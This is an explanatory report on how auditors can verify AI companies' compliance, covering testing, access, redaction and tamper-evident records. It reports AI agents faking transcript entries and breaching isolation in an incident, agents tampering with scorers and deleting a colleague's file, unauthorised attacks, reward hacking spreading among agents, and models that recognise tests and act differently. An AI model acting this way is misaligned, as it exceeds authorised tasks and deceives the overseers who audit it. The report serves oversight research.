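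The first task was to measure unfairness in 1,650 small models that made yes-or-no decisions. The probe estimated the gap between two groups' average decisions, where a gap of 1 would mean that one group always got a yes and the other always a no. Enlarging the probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. Allowing more queries, up to 100, reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes. Internal access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which is unsurprising because the gap depends only on the decisions.

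In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes substituted the model's response to a different question. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by the chance that it would rate a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the decisions scored about 0.50, regardless of the number of queries. Adding the raw score behind each decision raised this by 0.08 on average, the internal layer nearest the output by 0.06, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. Together, these additions brought the score to only about 0.69.

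The third task was to spot lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Without access to internal layers, 3,000 transcripts gave a score of 0.90 on the same scale. With one internal layer, 100 transcripts gave 0.92, and 3,000 gave 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, so an auditor who gets one layer has little reason to ask for more. With full access and the most data, the probes' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not been trained on.

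Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each audit objective. The experiments support this, but the exact numbers are unlikely to apply to real audits. The models in the first two tasks were tiny, and the lies came from a benchmark. None of the tasks involved minutes, logs or interviews, which are most of what a compliance auditor works with. Still, extra queries in the second task did nothing to expose a developer who swapped the answers, which is a warning for anyone who plans to audit a company through query-only access.

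### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each of which includes the access granted at the levels below it.

| Level | Duration | Access | Can detect | Can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents, key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
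| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial internal access, decision records, samples of training and test logs, staff from several teams | Negligence; selective reporting of results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as interference with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
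| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams, hardware checks, short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The latter might be, for example, companies that in the past year had produced a system within three months of the state of the art. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be practical by the middle of the year if companies invested in it. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but were unsure of both. AAL-4 is meant for cases where the parties barely trust each other, such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

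For a compliance audit, AAL-1 seems too low, because the auditor largely takes the company's word that it did what its documents describe. If those documents gave the wrong release date for the fifth model, the auditor would probably miss the nine days. An Illinois auditor would need to be able to reach the sample conclusion that Brundage and colleagues give for AAL-2, that the auditor "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment".

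### What METR got from OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident by the testing organisation METR shows what outsiders could do with a developer's raw records. It was not a compliance audit, because the investigators had no guideline to check OpenAI against. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) answered seven questions agreed with the company, mainly about what the agents did, why, and whether they hid it. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, and how good the company's own investigation and planned fixes were, and a compliance auditor would have wanted to start with some of those questions.

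The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, though they accepted free use of its models. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps this left, OpenAI gave them a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files from an online board the agents had used to coordinate. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and closed to research.

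To check for missing transcripts, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. If 3% of the messages had come from missing agents, a sample of 100 would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. This was a good check, but OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

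The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated when they were supposed to be isolated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored more than to steal the answers. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked some entries, so that the record showed a different command from the one they ran. All the fakes the investigators found were small experiments, but the investigators could not rule out that agents had also altered logs without leaving a trace. Auditors normally worry that the company will tamper with the evidence, but in this case the AI system did.

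Many transcripts were too long for a person to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They could not rule out that it lied. The findings about who communicated with whom are therefore more reliable than those about motives, which depend more on the model's interpretation of the agents' reasoning. A second model from another developer would have been a useful check, if OpenAI had been willing to give it access to the transcripts.

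Six days is also short for a full investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks one could take weeks or months, including the work of establishing how training produced the behaviour.

### Access to people

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who reports auditing around 30 AI companies, thinks an auditor given a million documents can make no more progress than one given none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," Chiodo says in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026). Chiodo also wants the audit team to include someone from every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit the missing role.

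METR's experience partly supports this. Its investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had assembled the data. But with AI's help, they also got through a huge volume of records in six days, so a million documents are no longer as useless as Chiodo suggests.

Interviews can show how decisions are made in practice and lead an auditor to records that nobody had thought to provide. They can also mislead, because people forget, protect colleagues or repeat what a manager has told them to say. If the company picks the interviewees, they may be as unrepresentative as hand-picked records. It is better for the auditor to choose names from the organisation chart, talk to each person without a manager or company lawyer in the room, and check important statements against the logs.

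A whistleblower channel lets staff raise problems that an interviewer can fail to ask about. For an audit, it should lead directly to the auditor rather than through management. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter that employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that broad confidentiality agreements hindered them. Daring Fireball's *Open Letter From AI Researchers* (2024) reproduces the passage. An explicit exception in these agreements would let staff speak to auditors. The auditor should look for records to confirm a tip, since the person who gave it may be mistaken or have a grudge.

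Legal permission to talk may not be enough if staff think they will lose their jobs for doing so. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's side of it.

OpenAI said its own investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company's statement in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company said there had been a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR.

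The researchers give a different account. Korbak says he was told, though not in writing, that he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang was told that the reason was opening an executive's email. Wang says the company had granted that access for recruiting and then failed to remove it when asked. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three deny leaking to the press and warn that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. They also fear that OpenAI will use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access.

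The public evidence does not show who is right. Staff who have seen a colleague escorted out after working with outside investigators may be more guarded in their next interview, even if OpenAI had good grounds. A company could reduce this fear by agreeing with the auditor in writing, before the work starts, on what staff may share and through which channels. Employees would then know the limits, and the company could still punish real leaks.

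### Protecting secrets without blocking the audit

Companies have good reasons to limit access. Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without its safeguards, and training methods are valuable to competitors. An auditor who works for several developers might carry ideas from one to another. Even query-only access carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used it to extract training data and copy a model's abilities.

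The simplest way to guard against leaks is to have auditors review material on site, which Illinois lets companies insist on, or on a company laptop that records its use. Brundage and colleagues also suggest borrowing "clean teams" from corporate mergers, where a few people see the secret material but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. Contracts can make auditors liable for leaks, and professional bodies could discipline them.

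In a secure computing environment, an auditor can test a company's model without seeing the weights or showing the company the questions. Keeping the questions secret also prevents the company from preparing the model for the test. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but so far only on small models that were not in commercial use. For now, a company that wants to protect its weights will mostly have to rely on locked rooms and supervised computers, which make an audit slower.

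Redaction is a harder problem because it affects what the public learns after the auditor has seen everything. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It also limited the investigators to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, though their private report had more than a hundred. Wijk and colleagues admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. When the report appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

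In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed somewhat better terms for outside evaluators working inside the company. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that reserving any right to redact gives up too much. Some security details are dangerous to publish, so ruling out all redaction goes too far. But "proprietary" could cover almost anything, and a company should not be the only judge of what counts as proprietary.

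METR's report offers a partial remedy by opening with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. An audit contract could guarantee the auditor the right to publish such a statement, or to write that the company had removed something important. Brundage and colleagues would also give the unredacted report to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator, who could check whether the redactions were justified.

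## Can testing a model show that it follows the rules?

Minutes, logs and interviews show what a company's staff did. Some guidelines also contain promises about the model itself, for example that it will stay within the task a user has authorised. To check such a promise, an auditor needs evidence of how the model behaves, and most of that evidence comes from tests.

### From a rule to a rate

The rule "Stay within the authorised task" is too vague to test directly, so the tester first has to invent scenarios in which breaking it would help the model succeed. In cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), for instance, a model must find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. The model is allowed to hack some targets but not others, and a forbidden target may offer a shortcut.

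The tester then needs a scoring rule. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or explicitly forbidden, and the model takes it to reach the goal by an unintended route. Searching the internet for the solution and attacking the machine the model is running on both count. The definition does not require an intent to deceive, so the tester doesn't have to work out what the model meant.

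Someone also has to apply the rule to many long transcripts. AISI used another language model for this, which it checked against cases of cheating that staff had found by hand. It treats the resulting counts as lower bounds because the model can miss cases. NIST searched old test transcripts for cheating and similarly warns that its figures show what its tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on a human or AI judge by planting shortcuts in the tasks and using a program to detect when a model takes them. This makes the scores more reliable, but a model could still cheat in other ways.

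Asking a model whether it followed the rules is not enough to show that it did. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they did not consistently acknowledge it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either.

A model can respond differently to the same task, so the tester repeats each scenario and reports the share of runs with a violation, with an uncertainty range. That share depends heavily on the choice of scenarios. AISI tested whether models disclose that they are AI, using questions written by people. Among 17 text models, the disclosure rate for direct questions ranged from 8% to 92%. The phrasing of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in responses, and the choice of model only 10–18%. AISI also found that only 31% of people ask directly when they are unsure what they are talking to, so repeating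 "Are you an AI?" a thousand times would give a precise disclosure rate for that question but would not show how the model behaves in most of these conversations.

The test setup also determines what the rate measures. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether it would attack targets outside its assigned task. Another AI simulated the whole environment, so the attacks could do no harm, and the testers switched off the filters that normally block such attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports a higher rate of unauthorised attacks than for two earlier OpenAI models. Because the filters were off, this is evidence about what the model attempts. If OpenAI had promised only that its finished product would not carry out such attacks, an auditor would need to repeat the test with the filters on.

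### Gray Swan's cheating rates

In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, the tracker gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

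| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

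The large differences in the table are real, but the small ones may not be. Claude Opus 5.5's uncertainty range runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the model may be no better than Gemini 4 Neon, though it is clearly better than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Very different kinds of failure can also produce the same average. A model would score 4% if it cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24, or if it cheated in 4% of the runs of every scenario. A company could perhaps keep the first model away from one kind of task until it fixed the fault, but that wouldn't work for the second. An auditor should therefore look at the results for each environment, which Gray Swan also publishes.

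Whether a rate of 0.8% violates a guideline depends on what the guideline says. If OpenAI had promised that its model would never exceed an authorised task, one well-documented run in which it did would break the promise. If OpenAI had promised to train the model to avoid such behaviour, the auditor would ask for training records, and the table would be almost irrelevant. Gray Swan's definition of cheating may also differ from the company's rule. Almost any rule would forbid deleting a colleague's file, but a developer could reasonably dispute a less obvious case.

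That dispute would be hard for an outsider to judge, because Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports the view that these rates are a warning about higher-stakes settings. Anthropic research cited by Faisal gives this view some support, since models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. But Gray Swan's cheating test uses ordinary tasks and does not measure how the same models behave when more is at stake or when they are under attack. In a 2025 competition run by Gray Swan (2025) and AISI, people trying to make 22 models misbehave succeeded about 62,000 times in 1.8 million attempts.

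### What 3,000 clean runs prove

Suppose an auditor tests the rule about authorised tasks in 3,000 independent runs and finds no violations. If the violation rate were 0.1%, the chance of this result would be only about 5%, by the same formula as for sampling records. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%.

For a model used ten million times a day, an upper limit of 0.1% on the violation rate still allows up to 10,000 violations a day. The true number may be zero, but the test can't show that. To lower the limit to one violation a day, the auditor would need about 30 million test runs without a violation.

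The limit also holds only if the scorer catches every violation. If it misses half of them, 3,000 apparently clean runs are compatible with a rate of 0.2%, or 20,000 violations a day.

It matters even more that the runs are independent. Suppose the 3,000 runs were 25 scenarios repeated 120 times each. In the worst case, the scenario alone determines whether the model breaks the rule, so all 120 repeats give the same result. The auditor then has only 25 independent observations, and the limit rises from 0.1% to about 11%. Most real tests fall between this case and full independence. An auditor who can do 3,000 runs should use as many different scenarios as possible.

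Even a perfect version of this test covers real use only if the model behaves there as it did in the test.

### Why behaviour can change outside the test

Test conditions can differ from real ones without the model noticing. Many tests use a single agent, while companies increasingly run agents in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so. If the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A low cheating rate for a single agent is therefore poor evidence that agents in a team will rarely cheat.

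Models can also recognise tests. A 2025 study by the research programme MATS and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, measured this ability using 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that leading models were nearly as good as people at telling tests from real use, although they suspected tests too often. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 once told its evaluators that it thought they were testing it, and asked them to be honest about it.

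A model's ability to recognise a test matters to an auditor only if it changes what the model does. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers edited models' written reasoning. Covert misbehaviour increased when they removed passages about being tested, and decreased when they inserted such passages from other transcripts.

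The edits may have affected the result, because models sometimes notice text that testers have inserted into their output. When AISI asked Claude Opus 4.5 about inserted text that went against its preferences, the model detected it in 9–35% of cases, with no false alarms. Models also often drifted back to their usual answers without reporting that anything was wrong. The experiment is still good evidence that awareness of a test affects behaviour, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

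### Who the model thinks is asking

In August 2026 the nonprofit AI lab Transluce published *User awareness in frontier models*, a study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues of whether models treat people differently depending on who they are. The researchers tested Claude with 280 user identities in four equal groups: famous people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. They used Claude Code, a programming tool that can include the user's email address in the text the model reads.

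The tasks were unrelated to the user's identity. Claude had to predict its own choice in a dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade an answer, and respond to requests that might be harmful. Each setup used 100 items per identity.

On average, the effects were small. Compared with ordinary users, famous people in AI made Claude 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had predicted, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve the problem. Its grades fell by 0.11 points out of ten. It did not refuse borderline requests more or less often.

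The effects were much larger for a few people. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own predictions fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. With the linguist Emily Bender, it was 14 points more likely to. Claude reasoned before answering 51% of borderline requests from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, compared with 19% of those from ordinary users.

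Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Confidence fell when the user was Askell in 22 of the models, and the fall was statistically significant in 16. They had picked Askell because of the large effects on Claude, so a typical researcher would not see the same results. When they repeated the full study on another model, GLM-5.2, Askell ranked 45th, and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had the largest effect.

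Changes in behaviour were easier to detect in the older models. The user's identity appeared in 64% of GLM-4.6's reasoning traces and 30% of Claude Opus 4.5's. The figure was below 3% for the latest GPT and Claude models, although their behaviour still changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that researchers do not really know how to solve this problem.

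The study does not show a model following a rule for some users and breaking it for others. Half the tasks had Claude predict or estimate its own performance, and these answers may not match its behaviour. But the result is still a problem for auditors, who may log in with the email address of a well-known safety organisation. They should run most tests from ordinary accounts and some under the names of real, powerful people, because tests with invented users would not reveal whether a model treats a minister or a chief executive differently.

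### The case against behavioural assurance

If a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, no amount of testing can verify some claims about it. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue this about three claims: that a model has no hidden objectives, that it will not start to escape human control, and that its capacity to cause a catastrophe is limited. They argue that laws and guidelines increasingly demand evidence for such claims, but behavioural tests cannot supply it and outside auditors lack the access to get it another way.

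The premise about the law is the weakest. Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents, but checked only four against the original legal text. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish assessments of catastrophic risk. They infer that such an assessment means little unless the developer can rule out hidden objectives, which may be true but is not in the statute. They also write that SB 53 has no civil penalties, but it allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. They concede that many regulators may deliberately ask for a documented process rather than proof of a result. Still, a company can claim that its model has no hidden objectives even if no law requires it to, and an auditor would then need a way to check.

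The premise about testing is much stronger, because a model that hides a property during a test leaves the same record as a model that never had it. There is evidence that models recognise tests and behave better when they do, so this is more than a theoretical worry.

A clean test is some evidence of good behaviour if a model with the hidden property is less likely to pass than one without it. This is often true of today's models. AISI caught every model it examined attempting to cheat, including one that ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. The evidence from clean tests will get weaker as models get better at spotting tests.

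Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests as sufficient evidence for many other claims, such as that a model has a capability or that its bias stays within stated limits. They single out Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit, because it mostly checks these more modest claims.

Critics can reply that regulators approve aircraft and medical devices based on tests that give only probabilities. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand how those products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions they have to work in. This seems right. A simpler difference is that a wing bends the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, while a model may behave differently during a test.

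The premise about access is now partly out of date. Seth and Sankarapu based it on what outside testers could routinely get under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. Illinois has since given auditors a right to all reasonably necessary materials, starting in 2028. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that in September frontier companies committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, testing and deployment. Neither is established practice yet, but lack of access no longer looks like a permanent obstacle.

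Seth and Sankarapu's argument holds up only in a narrower form than their title suggests. Tests can show that a model breaks a rule and can put an upper bound on how often it does so under stated conditions, but they cannot rule out a property that the model conceals. Seth and Sankarapu say they would change their minds if, over two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release using behavioural tests alone.

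### Sampling real use

Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor has to "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking." The obvious way is to draw a random sample of real tasks from the company's logs. If 3,000 sampled tasks contained no violations, they would support the same 0.1% limit on the violation rate, and the auditor would no longer have to assume that the test resembles real use. If the model cannot tell which tasks the auditor will read, it also cannot behave differently on those tasks.

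Some evidence suggests that monitoring would catch agents that break the rules. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes cases in which agents overstepped their instructions or deceived users. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But none of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them if the companies had applied it.

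Steinhardt objects that sampling does not let anyone anticipate a problem. That is a serious limit when one violation could be a catastrophe, so sampling can only supplement pre-release tests. It is less serious for frequent, minor violations. Sampling also raises privacy problems, because the auditor would be reading customers' work. In addition, a transcript does not always show what the customer had authorised.

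Public complaints are easier to collect than a random sample but cannot replace one. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier labelled 43% of them as overeagerness and rated 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the reports or knows how many uses went well, so auditors cannot calculate a violation rate from them. The reports would be more useful as ideas for test scenarios.

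The sample should also include work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face incident arose well before outsiders usually test a model, so a test of the finished version could not have caught it.

### Examining internal states

Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which a simple probe of a model's internal states caught 95–99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. If a model gave ten million responses a day and 10,000 were deceptive, such a probe would catch nearly all of those but also flag about 100,000 honest ones. It would help an auditor with access to the internal states decide which responses to read, but a flag alone would not justify a finding.

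Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial that would test one narrow claim, such as that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons, using three kinds of evidence from inside the model. A probe would predict from the model's internal states whether a request triggers a refusal. The company would then alter parts of the model to find which ones cause the refusal, and compare the model before and after safety training to check that the training produced them. An outside verifier would repeat the tests in a secure computing environment and publish the result, even if it was negative. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and some of the smaller experiments are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not the full set for the largest models.

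The objection Seth and Sankarapu take most seriously is that a probe might give consistent results without detecting what drives the behaviour. A company could even train its model to produce good probe results. They answer that three kinds of evidence are harder to fake than one. That is plausible but untested, and Goyal and colleagues' probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. If the trial fails, Seth and Sankarapu would rather narrow the claims that companies have to prove than accept weak evidence for them.

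### Limiting what is claimed

Narrower claims would help auditors however useful internal evidence proves to be. Apollo Research proposes that outside evaluators verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims instead of giving a general opinion on the model. A company can also replace a claim about the model's aims with one about its own controls, such as "no agent can delete shared files without a person's approval". An auditor could check that control from permission settings and logs, and the control would limit the damage even if the model had a hidden objective.

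For a behavioural test, a careful finding might read:

> We ran the released version of the model once in each of 3,000 scenarios, from ordinary user accounts and with all safeguards on. Our scorer detected no departures from the authorised task. In a separate check, the scorer caught 90% of known violations. We did not test the model in teams of agents, and we cannot rule out that it recognised some scenarios as tests.

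A reader can infer from this that the violation rate in such scenarios is probably below about 0.11%, and can see which situations the auditor did not cover. If the company's guideline says that the model "always" stays within the authorised task, the auditor should report that no violations occurred in the test and that it is undetermined whether the model always complies.

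## Can a company's records be verified without trusting the company?

An auditor usually has only the company's word that the model tested was the released version. Much of the other evidence also depends on the company's word. The company in the example could reword a log, leave the fifth model out of the records, or test one version and release another. Comparing records helps, but the company controls most of them. Three techniques from cryptography and computer security reduce how much an auditor has to take on trust. All three are better at exposing altered records than missing ones.

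### Tamper-evident logs

A hash function turns any text or file into a short fingerprint, called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to find a second input with the same hash. In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Suppose that the company's log has three entries about the fifth model (real hashes are much longer):

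| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 June: first customer gets access | none | 4a91 |
| 2 | 19 June: biological-weapons test ends | 4a91 | 7c1e |
| 3 | 20 June: test report filed | 7c1e | e25a |

Someone later changes "first customer" to "outside tester" in entry 1, because access for testers does not count as a release. The auditor recomputes the hash of entry 1 and gets b940, but entry 2 still contains 4a91. The mismatch exposes the edit, although the chain does not reveal the original wording.

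A more careful forger would put b940 into entry 2, recompute its hash, and do the same for entry 3. The chain would then be consistent again, but it would end in a different hash, say 03d7. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes a logging system of this kind, concedes that anyone who controls the storage could rebuild the whole chain in this way. Giving the latest hash to an outsider would expose the forgery. If the company had sent e25a to its auditor on 20 June, the forged chain would not match it.

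The outsider should also know how many entries there were, because deleting the last few leaves a shorter chain that still looks valid. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, records both the length and the final hash, but keeps them on the same machine as the chain, where a forger might change them too. Emailing both to the auditor every night would be safer and would cost almost nothing.

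A hash chain protects an entry only after someone has written it. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents looked for ways to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found that they did this because they wrongly believed the scorer would read the transcripts. A hash chain could have exposed later edits, but it would have preserved fake entries along with real ones. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes whether a log is complete from whether anyone has altered it. To test completeness, the auditor has to compare the log with a record that the agent does not write.

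Zhao illustrates the use of outside records with an invented firm that claims "a person approves every external email" its AI agent sends. The agent's log contains a user's confirmation for one email, typed into a chat window. But the firm's policy requires an approval issued by a separate server, and that server's log has none for this email. The mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, recorded the delivery. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the claim, whatever the agent's own log shows. If the server's log for that hour were lost, the auditor could not tell whether the email broke the policy.

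For the same reason, an auditor of the five models would want the access records kept by a cloud provider or payment firm, if the company uses one. Neither set of records would reveal a model that the company ran entirely on its own machines.

Hash chains are an established technique. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) calls work on audit logs comparatively mature and cites a NIST security standard that covers protecting logs from unauthorised changes and deletion. A draft internet standard for AI agents would require systems that follow it to keep tamper-evident audit records, but Zhao notes that the draft creates no legal duty.

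### Audits inside secure hardware

A log can record that a test took place, but it cannot establish which model produced the answers. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, address this by running the test in a trusted execution environment. This is a shielded part of a computer with encrypted memory, designed so that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter what happens inside. The audit works like this:

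1. The hardware starts a published piece of software and signs a statement identifying it. The company and the auditor check the signature.
2. The company sends in its model, encrypted so that only the secure environment can open it. The auditor sends in the test code and questions in the same way, so neither side sees the other's secrets.
3. The software runs the test. The hardware then signs a statement containing the result and the hashes of the model, the code and the questions, which goes into a public log.
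4. When customers later use the model inside secure hardware, the software checks that its hash matches the audited one. Each answer comes with a signed statement.

If the company had retrained the fifth model after the test, its hash would no longer match. But the hash check protects customers only if the company also serves the model from secure hardware. If it uses ordinary servers, customers have to trust the company about which version they get.

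Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks through Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), compressed to fit into memory. The prototype processed 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. An ordinary graphics processor processed 202 tokens per second, at $0.12 per 100,000. They expect that secure graphics processors could cut the extra cost to about five times that of ordinary ones.

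Compression also lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test, from 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the graphics processor to 51.4%. A company could therefore have a valid statement about a compressed model that behaves differently from the one it sells.

The auditor still has to trust the maker of the hardware, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such hardware. Running the audit on several makers' hardware would make a false result harder to fake, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the model. The signature also attests only to the test that was run, so an easy test gets the same signature as a demanding one. Seth and Sankarapu worry about models that hide a property during tests, and a model can do that in secure hardware too.

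### Checking how a company trained a model

Secure environments are too small to train a large model in. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works around this limit with AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a provider to fine-tune a model (train an existing model further). The provider trains on ordinary hardware but regularly saves the state of the computation and sends the customer a hash of it. Afterwards, the customer picks some training blocks at random, and a secure environment recomputes them. Because the provider has already committed to the hashes, it can't alter the blocks that the customer picks.

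With a 14-billion-parameter model, AFTUNE added 11–28% to training time and needed 179–304 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 training examples. Recomputing one block took 30 seconds to two minutes.

The chance of catching a dishonest provider depends on how it cheats. Jin and colleagues calculated these chances for an 8-billion-parameter model. If the provider skipped half the training steps, checking 5% of the blocks would catch it 99% of the time. If it replaced a tenth of the training examples, checking 20% of the blocks at random would catch it only 36% of the time, but checking 10% of the blocks where the data enter would catch it 98% of the time. Tampering with a tenth of the parameters is harder to detect. Checking half of the blocks would catch it only 50% of the time, or 75% with smaller blocks.

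Different chips also round numbers slightly differently, so recomputed values never match exactly. Jin and colleagues found that rounding errors in a common 16-bit number format could be large enough to hide malicious changes to a model's answers. They recommend using at least 32 bits to check answers.

An auditor could use such a system to check, for example, whether the company kept a promise to leave certain dangerous data out of a training run. The company could still leave a second run unrecorded, but if the released model's hash differed from the hash at the end of the recorded run, the auditor would know that the records were incomplete.

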